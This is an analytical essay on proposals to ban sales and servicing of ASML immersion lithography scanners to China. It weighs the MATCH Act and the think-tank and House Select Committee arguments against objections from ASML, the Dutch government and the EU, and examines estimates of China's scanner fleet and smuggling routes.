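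The committee has better evidence that restrictions on named companies are easy to get around. An investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen controls the chipmakers SwaySure, PST and PXW, as well as SiCarrier, a toolmaker that hopes to replace ASML. The committee links all of them to Huawei. The United States listed PXW in 2022 but did not list SwaySure or PST until December 2024. In the meantime, those two bought equipment from all five foreign toolmakers.

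Sales by Lam Research, an American maker of etching tools, show a similar pattern. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of its Chinese revenue that came from companies already restricted fell from 29% to 7%. The share from all companies restricted by February 2025, including those listed later, rose from 39% to 59%. Lam's sales had apparently shifted from listed companies to ones that Washington had not yet listed. The committee did not look for illegal sales and does not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

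Fedasiuk and Torres give a more direct example of a machine with a misleading label. They say SMIC has been testing an immersion scanner designed for 28 nm chips and using it for 7 nm. But the article they link to is about a Chinese-made scanner, so the test is poor evidence that buyers misuse imported scanners and better evidence that China is developing a substitute.

### Why they want to end servicing

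Fedasiuk and Torres write that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does this work at the fab. They argue that without restrictions on servicing, China's existing machines "could remain operational indefinitely". The Select Committee found that one of the seven repair centres ASML highlighted in its 2024 annual report is in China. ASML had also applied for US licences to send items to the chipmakers SwaySure and SiEn and to its own Chinese repair subsidiaries. None of the applications the committee saw had been approved, but ASML can supply most items from the Netherlands without a US licence.

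A second argument, made by Chiu (2026) in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, is that allied and American servicing speeds up work on Chinese scanners that are not yet ready for production. The committee also complains that ASML maintains machines for fabs that work closely with SiCarrier, a would-be competitor to ASML.

A six-month maintenance schedule does not show how much output a fab would lose if ASML's engineers stopped coming. Fedasiuk and Torres also write that after the United States restricted software in December 2024 that could help DUV machines do multi-patterning, Chinese engineers reportedly kept developing their own ways to make 7 nm chips on older ASML equipment. This weakens their argument, because engineers who can do that may also be able to take over some of the maintenance. The committee is less absolute about servicing than the think tank.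 It would let BIS license work needed to protect the "integrity" of a controlled machine, and it mentions lithography machines as a possible case.

### Why they think computing power matters

The Select Committee is most concerned about the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA's doctrine of "intelligentized warfare" relies on AI for sensing, assessing a battle and making decisions, and the PLA published nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* cites a Georgetown University study of thousands of procurement documents, which found that the PLA was trying to adopt AI across command, communications and intelligence. Fedasiuk and Torres put more weight on commerce. They want to keep Chinese AI companies short of the computing power needed to serve their models to customers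 worldwide.

The gap in AI chip supply is already large. The committee reports a US government estimate that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend AI chips in China in 2025, about 1.4% of the more than 14 million AI chips that American companies would install in the United States. Many of the American chips are also two to four times as powerful. The committee also cites a higher estimate of 800,000 chips for Huawei's 2025 production, which would be nearly 6% of the American number.

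Supporters of a ban see the gap as proof that export controls work, and they believe more scanners would help China close it. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked, but We're Still Losing Ground*, which AEI published in July 2026, describes Huawei as "on the cusp of producing advanced AI chips by the millions".

### The American Enterprise Institute's three proposals

The first proposal is to control scanners by their measured performance. BIS would set limits for wavelength, aperture, overlay and the use of immersion. Officials would no longer have to assess a buyer's stated purpose or prove that an exporter knew about misuse. Fedasiuk and Torres say this would stop only sales of machines that could make advanced chips after refurbishment, not every immersion sale.

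The Dutch and American rules already sort scanners by resolution and overlay, but a scanner over the limit would now face restrictions whoever the buyer was. A toolmaker can still design a new model to fall just outside a technical limit. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the Select Committee, warned that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as soon as that autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). He complained that the existing limits covered only machines already on the market. The MATCH Act avoids this problem by covering all immersion scanners regardless of performance.

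The second proposal is a countrywide presumption of denial, under which officials would refuse any advanced scanner for China unless the exporter persuaded them otherwise. A fab making 28 nm chips for cars might get Dutch approval today, but under this policy it could expect a refusal. Officials could still make exceptions, so the proposal is slightly softer than the ban in the April text of the MATCH Act.

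The third measure is to end servicing for machines in China that exceed the same technical limits. This rule would apply based on the machine, so a fab that was not on any list would lose ASML's help too. For both sales and servicing, Fedasiuk and Torres would try diplomacy with the Dutch first and use the foreign direct product rule only if that failed. They want all three measures at the same time.

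### What the Select Committee would add

The Select Committee made nine recommendations, several of them much broader than a scanner ban. It suggested countrywide controls on every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, because no toolmaker could design a product to avoid such controls and still supply a modern fab. BIS would grant licences only where a Chinese company already made a comparable tool in substantial quantities. Countrywide controls would also cover the older immersion models.

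The committee's other recommendations were to:

- align allied controls with American ones, with tariff reductions as a possible incentive
- restrict more companies, including logic chipmakers at 45 nm and below, and stop allies from supplying them
- prevent diversion through factory inspections, location tracking and notices of each export
- bar any fab in the world that uses American or allied tools from also using Chinese ones
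- control important components of chipmaking tools
- give BIS more money and staff
- reward whistleblowers
- support American and allied toolmakers.

The committee predicted that with restrictions this broad, China's production of advanced chips "would grind to a halt". That prediction depends on cutting off all five toolmakers, which together earned $38 billion from China in 2024, so it does not apply to a ban on scanners alone.

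A ban on scanner sales could slow the growth of China's fleet. China has 343 immersion scanners, according to *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026), and Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that it bought about 90 in 2024. By a rough calculation, if China imported that many in a year and its companies also built the 20 they hope to build in 2027, the fleet would grow by about 32%. Without imports, it would grow by 6%. Since 2024 was a year of stockpiling, a lower import rate is also worth considering, and if imports ran at half the 2024 rate, the fleet would grow by 19%. The 343 existing machines would keep running in all three cases.

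Fedasiuk and Torres believe those machines can already print the 1.6 million processor dies Huawei wants in 2026. If they are right, a sales ban would limit China's growth in later years, but only the loss of servicing could reduce what it can make now.

### Objections the supporters answer themselves

China might import a scanner in pieces through other countries and assemble it at home. Fedasiuk and Torres reply that this would be much slower and harder than buying a complete machine, so the law should control whole machines first and could add components later. This is convincing for new scanners but less so for spare parts, since a fab replacing a worn component already has the rest of the machine. Leaving components until later would also give Chinese buyers time to stockpile them, as they did with scanners before the Dutch tightened the rules in September 2024. The April text of the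 MATCH Act addresses this by covering components from the start.

Friction with allies is a larger problem. ASML's sales to China were nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its revenue, and Fedasiuk and Torres expect "deep diplomatic friction" with the Netherlands. The Select Committee answers that the demand would move elsewhere. It quotes Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive at the time, who said that if China could not expand, other countries would build the fabs and the outlook for 2030 would not change much. Wennink allowed for "a temporary hiccup", and his point about demand for machines does not address the Dutch government's objection to Washington controlling Dutch exports.

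Both papers favored persuading the Dutch first, but The Hague rejected the MATCH Act in November 2026. By then the United States was reportedly preparing to press for a near-total ban on sales and servicing, with possible sanctions if the Netherlands refused, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). This approach, which the think tank had proposed as a last resort, was close to becoming the main plan.

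Fedasiuk and Torres also accept that China would probably retaliate. They do not estimate the damage, saying only that letting China continue to stockpile would do far more harm. Retaliation can also lead the US to reverse a control, as when BIS suspended its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies under the 2025 trade truce. Officials would find it harder to bargain away a ban that Congress wrote into law, which is a good argument for legislation over another BIS rule.

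The Select Committee also addresses the objection that a ban would push China to build its own tools faster. It replies that China has made this a priority since 2015 and may already be spending as much as its toolmakers can absorb. It also argues that toolmakers need customers to test and improve their machines, and that controlling only a few tools would give Chinese companies a protected market for those tools. It therefore proposes restricting almost everything at once, so that Chinese fabs would shrink and their suppliers would have fewer customers. The MATCH Act's countrywide ban, however, covers only a few kinds of tool. Fabs outside the act's company-based restrictions could keep expanding with other foreign equipment and would have a strong reason to try a Chinese scanner.

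### The factual claims behind the case

Supporters of the ban need most of these claims to be true:

- Chinese companies will not be able to make good immersion scanners in large numbers for several years.
- Scanners limit China's output of AI chips more than other shortages do. The Select Committee cites an analysis in which a lack of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, could cut Huawei's output to about 300,000 chips in 2026. A scanner ban might still help in that case, because memory makers use immersion scanners too.
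- Chinese fabs are moving scanners bought for mature chips into advanced production, or could do so quickly.
- Extra scanners let China make many more working AI chips despite its low yields.
- Smugglers could not replace more than a small part of the lost imports.
- Scanners would lose much of their output without ASML's servicing, even if Chinese engineers took over and found spare parts elsewhere.

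## The case against a wider ban

Opponents of the MATCH Act make different arguments. ASML's executives say that selling older scanners keeps Chinese fabs dependent on the company. A pseudonymous lithography engineer fears that ending servicing would hand ASML's technology to its Chinese rivals. Some researchers doubt that hardware controls, however broad, work for long. The Dutch government and the EU mainly object to American control over European exports.

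### What ASML stands to lose

ASML has the most money at stake. Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China* puts China's share of the company's 2025 revenue at 33%, while CSIS's commentary *New Momentum, Old Problems* puts it at 27%. The higher figure may exclude servicing revenue.

ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall to about 20% in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. ASML (2026) forecast total sales of €43 billion to €45 billion for the year, so sales to China would be roughly €9 billion.

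The service revenue at risk is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, or 2 to 3% of ASML's sales. But IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales could be at risk. That is most of ASML's expected sales in China, so the loss would be that large only if it included dry scanners. The April text of the bill could have caused that, because it cut off five large chipmakers from every item US law can reach.

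ASML could probably make up some of the lost machine sales elsewhere. It can build about 130 immersion scanners in 2026, plans to increase that capacity by 30% for 2027 and is considering another 30% for 2028. It presumably expects more orders than it can fill today, which supports the Select Committee's view that demand would move to other countries. Servicing revenue is harder to replace, because the machines are in China.

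### Selling older machines to keep China dependent

Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, compared a ban to leaving someone in a desert without food. "How long does it take you to make your own garden?" he asked Reuters in May 2026, in remarks quoted by Global Times. In October ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology.

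Fouquet accepts some controls. In November he told the news outlet Semafor that governments need to protect very advanced technology, but should not leave a country so little hope that it doubles or triples its effort to build its own machines. He added that ASML had held nearly 100% of the Chinese market for almost 30 years, according to *阿斯麦CEO耍心机* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网).

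While a fab can buy an NXT:1980i, its managers have little reason to lose output by trying an unproven Chinese scanner. A ban would take away that option from every Chinese-owned fab at once, including those that make chips for cars. CSIS adds that the less the United States exports to China, the less influence it has later. Washington and The Hague can only threaten to withhold products that their companies still sell to China.

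Supporters of the ban reply that China will replace ASML anyway. Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chair, told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would "inevitably use these machines to build its own industry" and eventually push ASML out of the market. His view is partly supported by a policy CSIS describes, under which China began requiring fabs in December 2025 to source at least half of their equipment domestically. A fab could meet that target with Chinese etching and deposition tools and keep buying ASML's scanners, so the rule does not prove Fouquet wrong, but Beijing is creating customers for its toolmakers without waiting for a ban.

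Neither ASML executive has said how much faster Chinese toolmakers would advance under a ban, though the size of the effect matters. The table assumes that without a ban, China would import 45 immersion scanners in 2027, half the estimated number for 2024, and its toolmakers would meet their target of building 20. It shows what would happen if a ban doubled or tripled their output.

| Case in 2027 | Imported | Made in China | New scanners |
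|---|---|---|---|
| Sales continue | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Ban, and Chinese output doubles | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Ban, and Chinese output triples | 0 | 60 | 60 |

China ends up with fewer new machines under the ban in both cases. If a ban doubled Chinese output, it would backfire only once Chinese companies could build more than 45 scanners a year without it. If it tripled their output, the threshold would be about 23, just above the target for 2027. ASML's argument is therefore weak for the next year or so and becomes stronger as Chinese production grows.

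These figures favor ASML, because toolmakers can rarely double their output within a year by spending more, and early Chinese scanners may be slower or less accurate than imports. However, the table omits a later drawback of the ban. A Chinese scanner industry would outlast the ban, and no foreign government could stop it from developing machines better than the NXT:1980i.

### What a servicing ban could give away

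The argument about servicing comes from *Lithography War*, which @lithos_graphein published on the website LithoWar on 23 November 2026. The anonymous author claims 30 years' experience in chip lithography, but readers cannot check that or whether the author has a financial interest in ASML. The pseudonym and vocabulary suggest the author is the same engineer who wrote as Graphien in 2023, so the two are probably not independent sources.

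The argument runs as follows:

1. China has an estimated 350 immersion scanners in operation, worth more than $25 billion, or about $70 million each. ASML supplies their parts and servicing under contract.
2. A servicing ban would force ASML to abandon them.
3. Shanghai Aishengna, the company behind China's first domestic immersion scanner, would then be free to service the machines and copy them part by part.
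4. Aishengna would also gain access to the data the machines generate, which even the fabs that run them cannot see. ASML uses this data to improve its designs.
5. With the parts and the data, a Chinese company could build the scanners that the West refuses to sell, and export controls on lithography would no longer matter.

The third step seems to assume that the service contract restrains Chinese fabs today. A fab that let a competitor take apart its scanner would risk losing ASML's support, but a ban would end that support anyway and so remove the deterrent.

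The author also argues that continued sales keep Chinese toolmakers out of the market. If even Nikon cannot get its scanners into advanced fabs, the author reasons, exporting some ASML scanners to China would block any domestic rival "forever". The author thinks the United States can wait, since the chips China makes with its present machines will become obsolete. The author would limit China's production of advanced logic and memory chips through controls on other parts of the manufacturing process, and has promised to describe those controls in a second article.

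Fouquet also opposes a servicing ban. At a forum in November, with the US under secretary of state Jacob Helberg present, he said other technicians would soon take over the repairs if ASML's engineers left. 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, adds that ASML would lose track of how its machines were running. Chinese fabs would also keep their new maintenance skills if the policy later changed.

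No prominent supporter of the ban seems to have answered the LithoWar essay directly. Chiu came closest, a month before the essay appeared, by arguing that continued servicing helps Chinese toolmakers more than ending it would. Chiu also thinks existing US export rules offer a way to respond, which would make a new law less necessary.

Several steps in the LithoWar argument are open to doubt. Chinese companies own these scanners, and a toolmaker would need to dismantle only one or two of the 350 to study the parts. Fear of losing a service contract, if that is all that prevents this, is a weak deterrent to a project that the Chinese government considers a priority. The data could be a bigger loss, but after ASML left, Aishengna would still have to get past whatever protects the data that a fab cannot read today.

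Copying the parts may not be enough either. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues this about EUV machines, but immersion scanners use older technology and may be easier to copy. The LithoWar author says that China's earlier attempts at lithography failed because there are "no shortcuts". The warning about servicing holds only if ASML's data would provide such a shortcut.

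Congress could ban new sales and still allow servicing. ASML would keep its engineers in the fabs and control of its data, but Chinese toolmakers would gain the customers that, according to the same author, they now lack. This would not satisfy Fedasiuk and Torres either, because the existing machines would keep making AI chips.

### Whether hardware controls work at all

Fouquet and LithoWar both accept some limits on lithography exports. Others doubt that hardware controls achieve much, however broad they are. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), an early example by Ritwik Gupta, Leah Walker and Andrew Reddie, deals with AI chips and argues that closing one route mostly sends buyers and engineers to another. It found that the Chinese technology company Tencent had built its Hunyuan-Large model with Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that US rules still allowed at the time. More efficient software made up for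 some of the missing hardware, and Chinese companies were also using restricted chips.

Cut off from EUV, Chinese fabs bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. A ban on immersion scanners could in turn push them to buy Chinese-made machines or get more out of the scanners they already have.

CSIS argued in 2026 that "every blunt instrument applied accelerates Chinese indigenization" and shortens the time in which China still needs Western equipment. It wants the United States to export more critical technology to China.

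Supporters of the ban can reply that forcing China onto a costly substitute is still a success, since Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 was tiny by American standards. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in April that without these tools China could not make its own chips, probably for years, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). He overstated the effect, because China would keep the machines it already has. But CSIS itself estimates that domestic lithography production meets only about 1% of China's needs, so China has been much slower to replace foreign lithography machines than CSIS's general argument suggests.

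The evidence from AI chips also applies poorly to scanners, because Nvidia's chips are small and sell in the millions, while immersion scanners are large, few and nearly all made by one company. More efficient software reduces the number of chips needed for a given task, but it helps American companies as well as Chinese ones, and a company with ten times as many chips can still do more.

### The Dutch and European objection

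The Dutch government already restricts ASML's sales to China and wants to keep making those decisions itself. It lobbied against the MATCH Act in June and told Politico in November that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 2 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". He has also repeated ASML's argument that restricting the company too tightly would only speed up Chinese innovation. The Dutch parliament warned Congress that it risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

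Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch in opposing the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who took part by video. Germany has an industrial interest because Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf are key suppliers to ASML. The EU was also considering retaliation, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026).

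After the meeting, the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." He also defended the EU's existing controls as effective, with "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). This puts him at odds with both the Select Committee, which suspects that scanners sold for mature chips reach advanced fabs, and the critics who think all hardware controls leak.

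A wider ban would also be difficult in practice, because the EU has no equivalent of BIS and each member state enforces its own export controls. The Dutch government has required export licences for immersion scanners since 2023 without waiting for Wassenaar, so CSIS goes too far in saying that the Netherlands and Japan cannot impose controls beyond the Wassenaar list. But CSIS also expects new controls in either country to need a lot of legislative work, which would be hard to finish within the April text's 150 days.

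The bill's sponsors answer that the current rules favour foreign toolmakers over American ones, and Moolenaar adds that the Dutch and the Americans share the same security interest. European critics reply that Washington makes exceptions for its own companies and point out that it let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

The objection to American jurisdiction does not rule out a ban that Europe agrees to. In the Centre for European Reform's *US-China tech rivalry*, published on 9 December, James Green urges European governments to reject the bill's unilateral approach and seek a deal with Washington on China. He thinks such a deal is more realistic now because Europe has become more hawkish towards Beijing. If the Dutch government chose to adopt the same controls, it would remove the sovereignty objection, but ASML's warning about Chinese competitors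 would still apply.

### China's position and the risk of retaliation

China's Commerce Ministry says it opposes stretching the concept of national security to justify export controls. It says the bill would seriously disrupt world trade and chip supply chains, and it has promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies. The ministry's opposition is little evidence of whether a ban would work, since it says it has always opposed such controls.

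A wider ban also risks Chinese retaliation. On 7 April 2026 China's State Council issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws with unlawful reach beyond their own borders. Under Chinese decrees from 2026, a foreign company that drops a contract because of another country's sanctions risks severe punishment, according to IO+. If ASML had a contract to service a Chinese fab's scanners and US law required it to stop, the company could be forced to break either US or Chinese rules.

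A wider ban could provoke Chinese retaliation that harms other industries. After the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, Chinese retaliation disrupted supply chains and led to shutdowns at Honda plants in Mexico, according to CSIS. Beijing could also restrict exports of critical raw materials again. ASML now publicly opposes the MATCH Act and warns of knock-on effects across the chip industry (Boero, 2026, *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*).

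The Chinese memory chip makers CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's equipment, and CSIS warns that cutting them off would reduce supply during a severe shortage. Memory prices rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. Supporters of the ban would count some of this damage as a benefit, because a memory shortage would also hold back Huawei's AI chips.

### Facts that would decide between these views

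If ASML can still sell to China in 2027 and Chinese toolmakers build their planned 20 scanners, the orders will show whether fabs choose domestic machines when they have an alternative. Answering the data question would require technical evidence from ASML or from inside a Chinese fab.

| Question | Answer that favours the critics | Answer that favours a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Do Chinese fabs buy domestic scanners while ASML's are on sale? | Only a few, for testing | Yes, for volume production |
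| How much would a ban raise Chinese scanner output? | Enough to replace lost imports within a year or two | Too little to replace them for several years |
| Would ending servicing expose ASML's data? | Yes, and Chinese toolmakers do not have it yet | No, or they already have it |
| How much output do scanners lose without ASML? | Little, because local technicians keep them running | A large share, within months |
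| Do substitutes make up for missing scanners? | Yes, at a cost China will accept | No, and AI chip output stays well below demand |

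## How many immersion scanners China already has

China had received about 343 immersion scanners by early 2026, according to the most detailed published count. More than half arrived in 2024 and 2025, when export rules were already meant to keep them out of advanced logic fabs. Those machines officially went to fabs that make mature chips or memory. Nobody outside China seems to know how many of the 343 are now used to make AI chips.

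### The published counts

The count of 343 comes from the Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), which wants to ban all immersion sales to China. Shilov reported it on 5 October 2026, and WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) gives a breakdown. Other figures measure different things.

| Source | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CTS, October 2026 | 343 | Immersion scanners delivered between 2012 and early 2026 |
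| @lithos_graphein, November 2026 | 350 | Immersion scanners in operation |
| American Enterprise Institute, April 2026 | About 90 | Immersion scanners bought in 2024 alone |
| ASML's China manager, 2023 | 1,400 | All ASML lithography and measuring machines |

The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese buyers bought about 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. It multiplied the 129 that ASML shipped worldwide by China's 70% share of the company's immersion sales. It describes China's whole fleet only as "several hundred" machines. CTS also estimates about 90 for 2024, and 89 for 2025. Its 2024 estimate may not independently confirm the institute's, because CTS may have started from the same 70%, a Select Committee figure that TrendForce has also repeated.

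@lithos_graphein does not say where the figure of 350 comes from. The essay appeared seven weeks after Shilov's article, so the author may have rounded up the CTS count. But the essay's figure is for machines in operation, whereas CTS counted deliveries, and WinFuture says it is unclear how many of the better models still run. Both numbers can be right only if deliveries during 2026 made up for every scanner that fabs had retired or left in storage.

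It is also unclear which machines CTS counted. WinFuture describes the 343 both as machines that Chinese chipmakers have and as machines delivered to China. The second description would include scanners at Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants there, which do not help Huawei. The count may also leave out Nikon's machines. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* quotes a supply-chain executive who said most Chinese production lines use ASML or Nikon machines. If CTS left Nikon out, and Nikon's share of immersion scanners in China is the same as its worldwide share, estimated at 1.3% to 10%, the count is about 5 to 38 machines too low.

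The figure of 1,400 is four times as large because it includes other equipment. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* reports that ASML's China manager gave it in 2023 for all the company's lithography machines in the country plus its metrology tools, which measure wafers. The 600 in that title is for all DUV tools, not just immersion scanners. Most DUV machines are dry. Only 129 of the 374 that ASML shipped worldwide in 2024 were immersion scanners, and the House Select Committee on the CCP found that China also took most of ASML's dry machines in 2023 and 2024. By CTS's figures, China had at most 164 immersion scanners at the end of 2023, or about 12% of the 1,400.

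### A check against ASML's accounts

ASML's published accounts cannot confirm the CTS estimates, as WinFuture points out, but they do set a ceiling. For 2025 the calculation runs as follows:

1. EUV machines earned ASML €11.6 billion, which was 48% of its revenue from machines, according to Tom's Hardware. All its machines together therefore earned about €24.2 billion.
2. China's share was 33%, or about €8.0 billion.
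3. CTS estimates that Chinese companies spent a little over €11.6 billion on 179 scanners in 2024 and 2025, or about €65 million each.
4. At that price, the 89 scanners of 2025 cost €5.8 billion, 72% of what China spent on ASML machines that year.

The remaining €2.2 billion would have to cover dry scanners and metrology tools, which is plausible. If China had bought only immersion scanners in 2025, it could have afforded at most about 123.

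The estimate depends on the assumed price. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* puts an immersion system at close to $90 million, or roughly €76 million. At that price, €11.6 billion would buy 153 scanners instead of 179. The higher price probably reflects newer models that China cannot buy, so CTS's lower price seems reasonable for the NXT:1980i.

China's fleet has grown since CTS counted it. China's share of ASML's sales fell to roughly 16% in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). But ASML expects 20% of its full-year sales to come from China, and its total sales have risen so much that this would still be about €9 billion, including servicing. China may therefore be spending almost as much on machines as it did in 2025. If it is buying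 the same mix of equipment, it will receive another 80 to 90 immersion scanners in 2026, and total deliveries will pass 400 by the end of the year. This is a guess based on revenue, and it depends on a strong second half.

### Which models China has

| Model | Number | Overlay error, same machine |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980i | 270 | 1.6 nm |
| NXT:2000i | 6 | 1.4 nm |
| NXT:2050i | 22 | 1.0 nm |
| Not broken down | 45 | Unknown |

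The NXT:1980i family, which includes the NXT:1980Di and the NXT:1980Fi, makes up nearly four-fifths of the fleet. Most of the scanners China bought in 2024 were the Fi version, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

Shilov describes the 270 as capable of making 7 nm processors. The 28 newer machines can do so too, with less overlay error, which raises the number suitable for 7 nm to at least 298. (WinFuture gives this total as 296, apparently an error in addition.)

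Chinese fabs almost certainly bought those 28 before 2024, since ASML has not expected to get export licences for these models since then. The breakdown lists no NXT:2100i, an even newer model that ASML could also ship to China until 2024, but a few could be among the other 45. Those 45 may also include Nikon scanners and older ASML models such as the NXT:1950i, whose 3 nm overlay error makes it much less useful for multi-patterning.

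### How Chinese fabs bought them lawfully

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) believes advanced Chinese fabs have probably acquired some equipment in breach of US controls. But China could have acquired this many immersion scanners without breaking any rules.

Chinese companies bought many of their machines before the export rules took effect. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 24% in the second quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, according to Tom's Hardware, and the Dutch licence requirement for the NXT:2000i began that September. Some of these machines filled old orders rather than adding to a stockpile. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, admitted that the company had not been shipping enough tools to its Chinese customers.

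In the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, the economist Sander Tordoir attributes a surge in Chinese imports from the Netherlands to companies buying from ASML "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". But trade totals in euros do not separate immersion scanners from dry ones.

US lawmakers say that Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled in 2023 and again in 2024, according to IBS Electronics. If immersion scanner sales also doubled each year, the 90 that China bought in 2024 followed about 45 in 2023 and 22 in 2022. About 97 would then have arrived over the previous ten years.

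Stockpiling before the export rules took effect explains only part of China's fleet. The American Enterprise Institute describes a two-year window for Chinese buyers that closed in September 2024, when the Dutch government began to require licences for the NXT:1980i. Yet CTS estimates that China bought 89 of these machines in 2025, almost as many as the year before. If CTS is right, the Dutch government must have approved dozens of shipments after that date. The licence requirement has therefore mainly limited which Chinese buyers can get the machines, with little visible effect on how many China buys.

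Such a filter depends on knowing who the buyers are. The House Select Committee on the CCP calls companies such as SwaySure and PST "substitute entities". They could order freely from ASML until the US listed them. For four of the five toolmakers the committee studied, 45% of Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024 came from companies that were under some US restriction by the time of its report, though many of the sales predated the restrictions.

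Companies on the US Entity List could sometimes buy equipment lawfully too. BIS added SMIC to the list in 2020 under a permissive licensing policy, then granted licences to supply it with equipment. ASML's immersion scanners did not need a US licence at the time.

The Select Committee found that state-owned companies provided 69% of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, and that the share of each toolmaker's worldwide revenue coming from such companies had more than doubled since 2022. State ownership did not make these sales illegal. The committee's figures cover all kinds of equipment, but if immersion scanners followed the same pattern, about 62 of the 90 bought in 2024 went to state-owned companies. Beijing could presumably reassign those machines more easily than a private firm's.

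### Who has the machines and what they print

Neither CTS nor ASML has published a breakdown of the scanners by owner or type of chip, but the purchase dates give a rough upper limit on how many went to advanced logic fabs. From the start of 2024, an advanced logic fab that ordered an NXT:1980i could expect to be refused, so the 179 machines bought in 2024 and 2025 should have gone to other buyers. That leaves at most 164 that advanced logic fabs could have bought directly. The real number must be well below 164, because CXMT, YMTC and the makers of mature chips were also buying scanners before 2024.

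ASML's disclosures about its customers are consistent with this. Most of its Chinese sales in 2023 were for processes at 28 nm and older, and "mainstream logic" was still the main source of Chinese demand in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. However, ASML knows what its customers say they will make, which may differ from what they are making in five years.

Delivery counts include scanners that may still be in storage. Gerke reported in *China hortet ASML-Technik* in September 2026 that China's hoard of ASML machines should be enough for several years of expansion. If so, many are waiting for unbuilt fabs, and their owners could install them on whichever production line they think most urgent.

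A scanner's model name also does not show what it is used for. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* page describes the machine as suitable for "mid-critical" layers, those just above the most sensitive transistor layers, in both advanced and mature chips. ASML describes the NXT:1980Di as designed for volume production at advanced nodes. A scanner at a 28 nm fab may therefore be identical to one at SMIC's 7 nm plant, and the one at the 7 nm plant may print only the easier layers.

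To move a scanner from a mature line to an advanced one, a fab would have to take it out of production, reinstall it and match it to the machines already there. The fab would also lose the mature chips the scanner was making, which may be the bigger deterrent for a company with customers to supply. CTS considers such transfers likely enough that it wants to restrict spare parts and servicing at advanced fabs, as well as new sales. If Chinese companies moved just one in ten of the 179 scanners bought in 2024 and 2025, advanced fabs would gain 18 machines, almost as many as China's own toolmakers hope to build in 2027.

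## Whether scanners can be smuggled

Smugglers might get scanner parts into China, and perhaps an occasional whole machine, but they could not come close to replacing the 90 or so immersion scanners that Chinese companies have bought each year in recent years. The machines are too big and too few, and ASML watches them too closely. A Chinese company could much more easily buy a scanner lawfully for one fab and use it for another, and foreign governments would struggle to notice.

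People use the word "smuggling" for at least four things, and the evidence for them varies. In the table, "proved" means a court or enforcement agency has ruled on the case. "Alleged" means officials or unnamed sources have asserted it without publishing evidence, and "inferred" means analysts have deduced it from circumstances.

| What people call smuggling | Main example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
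| Shipping a whole machine in breach of the rules | American ion implanters sent to SMIC through South Korea | Proved |
| Shipping a whole machine in breach of the rules | An ASML EUV scanner in China | Alleged |
| Diverting a lawful purchase to a forbidden fab | Unrestricted fabs beside restricted ones | Inferred |
| Importing restricted parts separately | Nikon and Canon parts in a Chinese EUV prototype | Alleged |
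| Stealing designs | ASML trade secrets taken by XTAL, a company in California | Proved |

Neither of the proved cases involved shipping a scanner.

### Whole machines

Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, makes ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. In spring 2020 its managers began planning to move part of their production to South Korea, in case Washington restricted sales to customers such as SMIC. That September BIS told the company it needed a licence to supply SMIC, and a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan. Applied then partly built the equipment in Massachusetts, finished it at its Korean subsidiary and shipped it to SMIC without a licence.

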